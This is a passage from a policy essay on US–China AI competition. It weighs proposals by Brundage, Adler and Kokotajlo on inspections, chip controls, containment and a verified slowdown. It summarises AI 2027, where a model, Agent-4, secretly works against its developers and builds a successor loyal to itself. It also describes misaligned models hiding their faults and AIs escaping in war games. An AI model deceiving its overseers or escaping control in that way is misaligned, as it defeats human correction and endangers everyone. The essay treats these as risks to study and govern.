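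The paper calls this highest level "treaty-grade" and suggests that the United States and China may ultimately need it to verify cooperation on safety. It was not feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They guessed that audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

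The date is a problem for Brundage's argument, though, because he forecasts that computers will outdo people at almost every valuable computer task by the same deadline. Even if everything went well, the inspections would arrive at about the same time as the systems they are supposed to govern. He knows that arms control agreements have taken years to negotiate. In the meantime he recommends easier steps, such as joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major releases. These might build some trust, but they would not catch a government determined to cheat.

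### Chips, sanctions and force

Some governments might reject the standards even if they trusted everyone else to keep them. Brundage's chapter sets out a series of penalties for these cases. Countries could make access to advanced chips and cloud computing depend on passing inspections, and build chips with remote off-switches for use against confirmed violators. They could add tariffs, financial restrictions or a full embargo. If a country's AI posed a clear and imminent threat, for instance by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, a coalition could threaten military action. Brundage would also offer rewards, including early access to the commercial benefits of AI.

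He recognises that the threat of force may look a lot like the preemptive war he wants to avoid. But he says the coalition would be responding to a violation of well-defined standards, whereas preemptive war is likely partly because no such standards exist. This distinction is fair if the target had agreed to the standards and to some way of judging violations. Otherwise, the target would see rivals enforcing rules they had written themselves.

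The chip restrictions raise a similar difficulty, because they give China a reason to comply only if the United States would lift them once China had complied. But Brundage also wants the United States to stay ahead, and selling China large numbers of advanced chips would shrink the American lead. China could reasonably suspect that the United States would find a new excuse to keep the controls. It would have even less reason to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off. China was already favouring Huawei's chips over Nvidia's, and the more chips it makes for itself, the weaker the threat of restrictions becomes. Brundage notes that a separate Chinese supply chain would make compute harder to track and might leave both countries with less reason to negotiate.

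### Competing and cooperating at once

Brundage had set out the diplomatic side of his plan five months earlier, in the April 2025 article with Grace Werner, who later worked with him at AVERI. Brundage and Werner think advanced Chinese AI is inevitable, partly because of China's supply of engineers. They also argue that returns to compute diminish, so a tenfold increase in compute gives much less than a tenfold improvement in performance. An American advantage in chips should therefore produce a smaller advantage in what the models can do. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks that even a small advantage could be decisive if AI began to improve itself.

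They recommend what they call a dual-track strategy, in which the United States keeps competing for the lead while working with China to prevent disasters that would hurt both. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons and sales of nuclear power technology, but also signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines. They call for something similar before there is an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

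Brundage and Werner also argue that the United States should reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government. If the Communist Party thought American AI threatened its rule, it might neglect safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or combine its AI companies into a national champion. It might also build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. In April 2025 they did not think Beijing saw AI as an existential threat quite yet, and they wanted the United States to offer this reassurance before that changed.

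Aschenbrenner would make China a similar promise, but only after the United States had clearly won. Brundage and Werner would make it while Beijing could still choose whether to race, and so had more to offer in return. But if AI can make a dictatorship permanent, reassuring the Party about its survival may help bring about the outcome Aschenbrenner most fears, a risk that Brundage and Werner do not discuss. The promise would also be hard to make credible. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that America and its allies had to stay ahead of the Party because AI could enable repression on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power.

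The two authors also thought Donald Trump might be well placed to make a deal. In his first term he had looked for shared interests more than shared values, and they expected fewer quarrels with China if Washington stopped trying to lead a liberal international order. They took his remark that AI might become "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control. They also hoped for help from Elon Musk, who had influence in the administration, did business in China and had long worried about AI. Musk left the administration about five weeks after the article came out.

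The two governments did start talking about AI. In 2026 the think tank IFP urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. That advice suggests that much of what Brundage and Werner wanted had not yet been done. Vice President JD Vance gave one reason for hesitation in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

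Some critics oppose any deal. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the claim that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because of the power it could give states. Brundage would accept that starting point. He and Werner concede that the two countries' interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power, and claim only that both would lose from a pandemic or an AI that nobody can control.

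### What changed after the departure post

In October 2024 Brundage mostly blamed a "zero-sum mentality", which he wrote made corner-cutting and an attack on Taiwan more likely. He wanted researchers, companies and governments to find ways to keep Western AI from looking like a threat to other countries, and he knew many people would find this naive. He was also dissatisfied with the other ideas about international competition. He called racing as quickly as possible an especially bad idea, and he found the proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, vague.

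By September 2025 he was putting more weight on incentives, which would push even well-meaning leaders to take risks, and he had added sanctions and the threat of force to his remedy. In the departure post he had thought it very likely that Western countries would continue to outcompete China substantially, but six months later he and Werner wrote that the gap had closed substantially. He reached the same conclusion both times because it depends on China having dangerous AI rather than on China catching up.

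The post also mentions an idea that he did not develop in the later essays. Several countries could share a veto over very large uses of compute, which might let them pool their safety and security work without giving any one of them control. He warned that this might be hard to put into practice. A shared veto would address the fear of American dominance more directly than chip controls do, since the United States would have to accept it too.

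### His forecasts for the end of 2025

The chapter predicted that AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. This was too early. Epoch AI reports that by then the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was 80.9 per cent. Most of these problems are small repairs that professional programmers make routinely. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40.7 per cent. Few mathematicians could do as well across so many fields, but this is not superhuman performance in almost all aspects of mathematics. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these scores are evidence against his date but little evidence about whether he was right to expect such abilities soon.

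He did better on biology. He expected AI to make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of the year, and OpenAI did raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from medium to high. Under the company's 2023 definition, a model can reach that level by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. The rating doesn't measure how much easier an attack has become. The typical participant in a survey of 421 forecasters had put the chance of OpenAI raising it to high at only 30 per cent, but Brundage already knew that the company expected its models to cross the threshold in the near future, because he and Werner had quoted it saying so in April.

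His prediction of a "transformation of cybersecurity" is harder to grade. The best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, rose from 35 to 82 per cent over the year, compared with the 62 per cent that the typical forecaster expected. That shows a big change in what AI could do, but not that attackers or defenders had changed how they worked. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is skilled at finding software flaws, did not appear until April 2026.

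He also expected more people to notice AI's economic effects. By the end of 2025, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached an annual rate of $30.4 billion, almost double the typical forecast. But public concern had hardly changed, with only about 0.6 per cent of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

Elsewhere Brundage predicted that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive in 2025. The review *2025 in AI predictions* judged this "likely false", finding no strong sign that it had happened. That verdict may be a little harsh, because he was predicting a capability, and a dangerous capability can exist for some time before anyone uses it to cause a disaster. This also makes his prediction very difficult to check.

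Brundage has an open bet with Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. If AI can do eight of the ten by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They also wrote that Brundage was not sure such rapid progress was ideal and thought there should be "brakes".

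Brundage once told people to spend less time on forecasting, because many good policies do not depend on exact dates. In the departure post, he said he had changed his mind after concluding that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent. That gives him a reason to emphasise early dates, though it doesn't make them wrong. Later dates would make his plan more practical, since governments would have more time to negotiate standards and develop the inspections that were still infeasible in January 2026.

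## Steven Adler: being first does not end the competition

Brundage worries mostly about what could go wrong while countries compete. Adler considers what would happen if the United States safely built powerful AI before China. He thought about this case constantly while he worked at OpenAI, and he concluded that the endgame would still be complicated.

Adler's warning of January 2025 assumed that nobody knew how to control very capable AI. If so, the race is "a race towards the edge of a cliff", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Adler's "Contain and verify", published that May, doesn't depend on this assumption, so even someone who is sure that American companies can control their AI has to answer its argument. Adler doesn't object to an American lead. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), a podcast interview with the law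 scholar Kevin Frazier, he called wanting to be ahead of China "a reasonable goal".

### The missing finish line

Adler thinks the competition would continue after one country reached AGI, unlike a race, which you win by crossing the line first, or Connect Four, where four in a row ends the game even if your opponent would have got there on the next turn. A country that reaches AGI second can still catch up or overtake the first, and even if it stays behind forever, it can become dangerous. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

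The country that builds AGI first might even help its rival by giving it a better model to steal. Adler told Frazier that no leading AI company claimed it could keep its model weights from a determined Chinese government. Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, expected AI capabilities to spread even faster than past weapons did, because digital technology is fairly easy to copy or reverse-engineer.

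Some people who want America to win accept much of this. Dean Ball worked on the Trump administration's AI strategy, titled "Winning the Race". In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he admitted that he doesn't love the title and that "unbounded, multi-dimensional" competition would be more accurate, though too long for a title page. He was confident that the relevant officials understood the difference.

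This argument is less effective against Aschenbrenner, because the intelligence explosion he expects would effectively be a finish line. Adler's comparison works only if being first does not bring decisive power.

### Containment and the nuclear-command example

Adler thinks a good outcome for the United States might require "containment", by which he means stopping China from ever reaching a certain level of AI capability, because reaching that level first isn't enough.

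His example is nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, communications and procedures that a president uses to learn of an attack and order a response. Suppose American AI could disrupt China's system nine times out of ten, while Chinese AI could disrupt the American system one time in twenty. (These figures are invented. Adler says only that a small percentage would be a problem.) The United States would be far ahead, but its own system would still be vulnerable. In a crisis, a president who thought the order to retaliate might not get through could be tempted to strike early. China's leaders would have even more reason to strike early, because their system would be much more likely to fail.

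This is why Adler describes containment as a mutual interest. Each country wants the other never to have certain kinds of AI, regardless of which is ahead.

Better AI could also help with defence by finding and repairing weak points before an enemy finds them, but Adler told Frazier that there may be too much infrastructure to defend against cyberattacks. Even a country that always had the stronger AI could leave a gap somewhere in its power grid.

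A made-up example shows why arriving first doesn't end the competition. Suppose a trailing rival has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous capability each year, independent of other years. The chance that it fails five years in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that it succeeds within five years is about 67 per cent. Within ten years, it is about 89 per cent. These figures don't depend on when the leader reached the capability.

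A lead can still matter if the leader uses it to lower the yearly chance from 20 per cent. If export controls held the rival back completely for two years and then stopped working, the five-year chance would fall to about 49 per cent. If they halved the yearly chance for all five years, it would fall to about 41 per cent. To keep the five-year chance below 5 per cent, the leader would have to hold the yearly chance to about 1 per cent. The yearly chance would probably rise as chips got cheaper and ideas spread, so the leader would have to work harder each year to keep it down.

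Adler does not say exactly which capabilities China must never reach, and they would be hard to define. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair a power grid or attack one, so a government that tried to forbid only dangerous AI might end up forbidding most advanced AI.

### Verifiable yielding

Containment has to last, so Adler adds that China must "verifiably yield". It must stop trying to build powerful AI, and the United States must be able to confirm this. Otherwise China might eventually overtake the United States. It might also lose control of its own AI while rushing to catch up, and the harm could spread beyond China.

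In May 2025, Adler thought researchers had badly neglected methods for confirming that another country is not building AGI. He wanted governments to invest heavily in these methods and to write treaties that could enforce the findings.

Adler argues that a government that wants to win the race needs a way to check that its rival has given up, and that much the same methods would let a government that wants to avoid the race check that its rival isn't racing. If those methods existed, the two countries could use them before racing rather than afterwards. Adler told one reader that he wanted people who insist on racing to see what it would take to end the competition, and he wanted everyone to notice that the things needed for "winning" would also support cooperation.

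I think he is right about the research, but the politics differ more than he allows.

A defeated country may have to accept inspectors, as Iraq did after the Gulf War, though it still obstructed them for years. Two closely matched countries will let inspectors in only if both do, so the United States would have to open its own laboratories to checks that satisfied Beijing. Having methods for inspection would not be enough to make both countries agree to it.

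### Would China ever yield?

One reader of the essay could think of no reason why China would agree to yield. Adler suggested that countries could instead develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration. China would then give up building it alone but would still have access to the technology. That is easier to accept than surrender, but the United States would have to share something it expected to win, and someone would still have to check that neither country was running a secret programme.

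Another reader thought mutual containment could only mean a commitment to stop short of superintelligence, which everyone on Earth would eventually have to keep. The reader considered defending against superintelligence as hopeless as playing chess against the best computer, and preferred to work on giving it good values, since it would then matter little which country built it. Adler replied by asking whether the reader assumed Adler disagreed that a halt was needed. If Adler agrees, his proposal is more ambitious than its title suggests, because a deal between two governments would not bind a third that later acquired enough chips.

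Frazier also worried that China, which has put a lot of effort into open models and into getting businesses to use AI, might gladly give up AGI, a race it expected to lose anyway, and then make the rest of the world depend on its ordinary AI. Adler answered that this assumes the United States would otherwise have won, whereas trying to build AI smarter than any human is very risky even without a foreign rival. His answer repeats his warning from January and does not address the commercial worry. But an agreement that covered only the most dangerous systems would leave American companies free to compete for the customers China wants.

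In a more cautious proposal published in July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers binding agreements "with real teeth" probably impossible for now. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This could make an AI accident in China less likely, but it would not provide containment, because China could still use an AI it fully controlled against American nuclear command.

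### Letting a dominant lead do the work

A hawk can accept everything Adler says about finish lines and reply that a big enough lead would by itself let the leading country enforce containment. In the *V. Parting Thoughts* section of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence "the most powerful weapon mankind has ever built". If one country had it and its rival did not, that country could perhaps find and sabotage every hidden data centre, and offer generous terms to a government with no better option. Accepting the offer Aschenbrenner plans to make to China would be a form of yielding, because China would have to give up its own superintelligence projects.

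*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, asks people who say this what they would do if America got AGI a year before China. America could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, bomb them, share the technology to buy China off, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth while China catches up. Gwern suspects governments would put off the drastic options and settle for something easier. The United States did not bomb the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although the mathematician John von Neumann favoured doing so.

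Aschenbrenner's offer is an answer to Gwern, but it depends on a president willing to carry out the threat behind it and a lead that China recognises. If Beijing believed it could still catch up, or could hide a programme well enough, it would have little reason to sign.

Adler accepts that a lead might make China yield. But because both countries see the stakes as so high, he thinks the lead might have to be truly dominant, and he considers that far from assured even if the United States could ultimately outrace China. He does not say how many months ahead the United States would need to be. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months to allow time for safety work. A lead long enough for careful testing could still be far too short to make a nuclear power give up.

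Someone unsure which side is right could pursue both a lead and an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage, and speeding up the development of technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. Adler would presumably welcome the combination, although pressing the lead harder may make China less likely to believe that an agreement would bind America too.

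### Making cheating less worthwhile

Adler also wants to lower the stakes, for example by "hardening" the world against what powerful AI could do. Better-protected power grids and stronger defences against biological attack would help no matter who the attacker was, and any country could start on this work without China's permission.

Hardening is also relevant to Aschenbrenner's claim that an AI treaty would collapse because a country that cheated could win everything. Adler told Frazier that the United States and China had agreed about AI in nuclear command. He thinks this was easy because neither gains much by handing its nuclear weapons to an AI, and he wants to make other questions more like that one. Good defences might make cheating less tempting, as Aschenbrenner says the large arsenals of the 1980s did. It is unclear whether any defence could do this against superintelligence, and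 the reader who made the chess comparison would say that none could.

The other way is to share safety standards. Adler told Frazier that people need to be able to trust an AI system even if they deeply mistrust its developer, which applies to rival companies as much as to rival countries. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper with a co-author at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes four minimum safeguards that such standards might include for when AI agents do much of the work of developing AI. Researchers in both countries can evidently agree on a text, though their agreement doesn't commit either government.

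### Companies have the same problem

Adler had made much of this argument about companies a month earlier. Anthropic often speaks of a "race to the top", in which a careful developer makes safety a selling point and its competitors have to follow. In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), Adler agrees that this sometimes works, as when customers notice that a model is unreliable and its developer hurries to fix it. But he argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, and Adler remarks that if this is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast one". He wants rules that "lift up the floor" for every developer.

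Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that annoy customers, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would not be customers.

In April 2025, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for the most advanced models. A company that tests for a month while its competitor tests for three days loses almost four weeks. If both must wait a month, neither falls behind by using that time to test. Adler told Frazier that companies increasingly had only days between finishing a system and wanting to release it, while some important tests take much longer. He wanted a norm of waiting "at least a few weeks".

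Lack of time is only part of the explanation, though. Adler ran free tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, that OpenAI had not used. They took him about an hour and cost around 20 cents, so running them would not have put OpenAI behind its rivals. A waiting period would therefore need some requirement about what companies do while they wait.

The American government has since moved a little in Adler's direction. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and includes no mandatory testing and no veto. Thirty days is also a maximum, whereas Adler wanted a minimum. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days,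 according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* reports that Trump put off signing that draft because he worried it could "get in the way" of competing with China.

Outside testers still had little leverage that July. One told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). By October the government had not published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner found it unclear which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

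A test before public release might also come too late. Adler thinks the riskiest moment may be when a company's own staff first use a new model, perhaps to write the security code meant to contain it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime.

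In a race, such a rule would set a company back more than a delay before release would, because the company couldn't use its best model to help build the next one. If only American companies had to wait 90 days each time, China could use the delays to catch up. If Chinese companies had to wait too, neither country would fall behind, but an auditor trusted by both governments would have to see the fingerprints from companies in both countries.

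## Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project: a verified slowdown with China

Kokotajlo and his colleagues draft an agreement with China, whereas Adler only describes what one would have to achieve. *AI 2040: Plan A* goes year by year through a deal that delays superintelligence, with supplements on how each country would verify the other's compliance and what would happen if the deal collapsed. In their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the two countries race.

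### The race in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to win "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors. China steals one of its models, and by the autumn of 2027 the leading Chinese company is about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

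The decision is hard mainly because OpenBrain may lose its lead to China if it stops for more than a few weeks. In one ending, the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and builds safer models, while the government pools American companies' compute to stay ahead. The newsletter Faster, Please! called this second ending "cautiously hopeful", although it still leaves a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

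In the story, rivalry with China tempts the committee to keep using a model it has good reason to distrust. A reader might still take the story as an argument for racing. The better ending is possible only because America has enough of a lead to slow down, which could suggest that it should build a bigger lead and guard its models more closely, as Aschenbrenner says. Kokotajlo and his coauthors offered the story as a forecast, and they wanted neither ending.

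Of the five authors, only Kokotajlo had worked at a leading AI laboratory. The others were Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Plan A has six named authors, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexander is no longer listed, and the new names are Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research. Kokotajlo again seems to be the only former lab employee, so Plan A is mostly the work of forecasters and researchers from outside the labs.

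### Five options for a president

Kokotajlo explained the plan at length in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the scenario this happens a little later. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election, and the new president has roughly five options:

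- Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing": companies race as fast as they can, and the government puts AI in charge of weapons and factories in order to beat China.
- Plan C: the United States still races, but spends some of its lead on safety rules. The rules have to be modest, because they can't cost more than a few months.
- Plan B: the same, but the United States also sabotages Chinese AI to make its lead last longer.
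- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down, and each checks that the other is doing so.
- Plan S, for "shut it all down": existing models stay in use but nobody may build new ones.

Aschenbrenner's strategy is close to Plan C, but with a longer lead to use. Amodei's chip controls are a peaceful way to get some of what Plan B gets through sabotage. Kokotajlo objects to all such strategies mainly because he thinks they gain too little time. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. They also can't rely on fixing faults as they appear, because a clever model with the wrong goals might hide its faults until nobody could correct it.

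Aschenbrenner talked about stopping for six months and wanted a lead of about two years. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough to make AI safe if only humans did the research. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion AI researchers that were about as good as people and really trying to help. If he is right, America could not plausibly get far enough ahead to make AI safe on its own, so it would need an agreement.

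### Slower research, in public

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal in which both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles: buy time, publish research, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible.

To gain time, governments would forbid companies from letting AI improve itself at full speed. In the story, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries install monitoring equipment. It then continues at something like the pace of recent decades, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, once AI is as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession. They use a vast number of copies of this AI to work on alignment, and the pause can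 go on indefinitely if that work fails.

Life would still change quickly under this slowdown. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032 and 2033, and countries later limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend" paid for by AI.

The authors also worry about going too slowly. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran hardly lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A country that hid a few of its chips might reach dangerous AI on its own in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, developers will need less hardware to train dangerous AI, until a university's computers are enough and inspectors can't keep track. The authors therefore want to use the time well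 and finish within a decade or so.

The principle of publishing research is much more radical. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, but those that train leading models would publish logs of their work, including designs and alignment methods. Companies would not publish the model weights, so a terrorist could not download a model and strip out its safeguards. Kokotajlo wants the public to see what values a company gives its AI, because a chatbot that subtly favoured one candidate could influence an election without anyone noticing. He also thinks outside scientists and rival companies would spot a dangerous experiment faster than an auditor who visits once a month. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He admits that the publishing requirement is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

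If research is slow and public, other companies and countries will catch up, which the authors want. They fear that otherwise one to three companies, or one president, might command an army of superintelligent AIs that nobody could resist. A country that expects to catch up also has less reason to start a war. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other countries would join what the story calls the Consortium. Kokotajlo is frustrated by critics who think he is proposing a single global regulator.

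### Mutually assured compute destruction

A slowdown could make things worse if it later collapsed. Suppose the leading companies are a year away from superintelligence in 2029, and governments stop them. By 2033 the world has many more data centres. If the deal then fails and the race resumes, the companies might need only a month. So the authors want each country to be able to destroy the compute the other has built since the deal began. They call this mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD.

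They suggest two ways to do it and would use both. New American chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a coded message from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In the cruder method, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that staff would wreck their own chips before soldiers reached them, which would have the same result.

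Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be expensive but nearly bloodless. He hopes that the loss of some buildings in Mongolia would not start a world war, as a Chinese missile strike on a data centre outside Washington easily could. The plan depends on Mongolia and Canada agreeing in advance, since otherwise the soldiers would be invading a third country. He says other countries could take their place, and that some would want the money, a share of the data centres and a say in how AI develops. He concedes that hosting the sites would give the hosts real power over American and Chinese AI.

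In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi calls MACD a version of MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction. Under that earlier proposal, rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. MAIM relies mostly on weaknesses that data centres already have, whereas under MACD each country would deliberately build in a weakness and give its rival the means to exploit it.

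### The authors' odds

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. The 80,000 Hours summary compares this to Russian roulette, where the risk is about 17 per cent. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

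He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He considers it more likely than not that people will lose control of AI if the race continues. If that chance is 50 per cent, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of adopting Plan A would lower the overall risk by about three and a half points. But these numbers are rough guesses. By the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast, he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

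He most fears that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they believe it is safe. This could happen at any time but is most likely early on, before regulators have much experience. After that, he worries that the deal will collapse, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

The team has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most started a few months before AI research was automated. The United States and China usually raced. They sometimes agreed to shut everything down after an AI had escaped, but by then it was usually too late. About ten games started with both countries already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the countries limited compute without making research public, made little progress on alignment, and lost control after a new American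 administration lifted the limits. In another, the AIs were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

The games are useful for finding ways the plan could fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it would. The person playing the AI usually decides whether it is aligned, and the Plan A games assume that both governments already want the deal, when getting them to want it is the hardest step.

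### Who decides what is too dangerous

Plan A explains at length how governments would monitor each other but says very little about how they would settle disagreements. Critics argue that this leaves the deal incomplete. Trade agreements, for instance, include procedures for resolving disputes so that the stronger country can't get its way every time. A leader who signed Plan A would be letting a rival cripple the national economy, and would surely want to know the rules for settling disputes first.

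Kokotajlo gives an example of the problem in which a Chinese company starts work on AI that learns on the job, which might make it much more capable and break existing safety methods. Everyone can see this because the research is public. The United States asks China to stop the company, and the Chinese regulator says the work is fine. Destroying China's compute would be out of proportion, so the United States threatens tariffs or some other ordinary penalty, and the two governments argue.

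Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts will disagree about whether an AI experiment is about to get out of hand. A government might also use the switch for other reasons. China might gain from destroying both countries' compute if its economy depended less on AI than America's did, and an unstable leader might do it in a rage.

The authors debated how many rules to include and chose to leave most disputes to bargaining. Kokotajlo hopes a more formal process will develop later and would welcome a better design. He compares the plan to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when they coordinated constantly while spying on each other. He also argues that governments will bargain better if they can see what is happening.

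That last point convinces me that the world would be better off with the deal than without it, but the critics doubt that anyone would sign. The wartime alliance also had a common enemy that both sides could see, whereas Beijing and Washington would first have to agree that uncontrolled AI threatens them both.

Another worry is that the two governments would keep the parts of Plan A they liked and drop the rest. They might keep monitoring each other's data centres but end public access to the research, or start reading people's conversations with AI. Kokotajlo replies that governments could abuse their power under the other plans too, and that having more companies in more countries at least makes such abuse harder. Some critics think only a complete shutdown would avoid the problem.

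### What Washington would give up

A national-security official might object that publishing all research gives China the best American ideas for nothing. Kokotajlo agrees that it is a serious concession. Under the scenario's deal, he says, the United States would keep its "compute lead" but give up its "algorithms lead". He would accept different terms if they made the deal fairer.

Aschenbrenner would think this a terrible trade, since he considered America's advantage in algorithms so important. But he also expected China to steal the algorithms. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence is already inside all the American AI companies. If that's right, publishing the methods would hurt America much less than it seems. The new data centres would also protect model weights much better, for example by using cables too slow to carry a whole model out.

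He also answers that Americans have their own reasons to want the deal. An official who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy should also worry about whether it will stay one. A president or chief executive who controlled superintelligence might no longer need voters or soldiers. Aschenbrenner trusted the Constitution to prevent this, but Kokotajlo does not.

It is less clear that both governments would want the deal at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds if they realised they were not going to catch up. But the further behind China is, the less reason the United States has to stop. Kokotajlo guesses, without much confidence, that the United States is less likely than China to want an agreement. Fear of losing control would avoid this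 problem, because it gives the country in the lead as much reason to stop as the one behind.

He also thinks export controls have probably made a deal harder, partly because of smuggling. If Chinese companies have bought chips secretly, even the Chinese government may not know where they all are. The government could sincerely want an agreement but be unable to prove that it had no hidden data centre. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

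### The problem of dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the compute built up during the deal to dry tinder. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he argues that how much the buildup matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But suppose a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent. Then a deal that filled the world with idle compute and later collapsed could cause the explosion it was supposed to prevent.

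The proposal relies on MACD, so a lot depends on whether anyone would use it. Davidson doubts anyone would. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by firing back. But if China broke the deal, the United States could keep its data centres by doing nothing. It would know that if it acted, China would retaliate, and that losing the data centres would impoverish Americans. China might therefore gamble that the United States would not act.

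Kokotajlo says the cost is deliberate, so that countries would destroy data centres only to stop something they feared even more, rather than over a tariff. He accepts that this could go wrong. In his example, a pro-AI president takes office, and after some real progress on alignment, some American companies say they can see a safe path to superintelligence and start letting AI improve itself. Other countries have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies, so they hope for the best. He thinks even this would be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

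That may be true of the danger from AI itself, but I don't think it makes the deterrent credible. Kokotajlo expects the deal to get more stable each year, as both countries get richer from AI and have more to lose if the deal ends. The same growth makes it harder to believe that either country would use the deterrent. After the economy has doubled every year for several years, the new compute might support most of what people consume.

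Davidson would restrict compute instead and let algorithms improve. Companies that started racing again would first have to build data centres, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative". His team's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* adds that this approach might be easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement guessed that a version of it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

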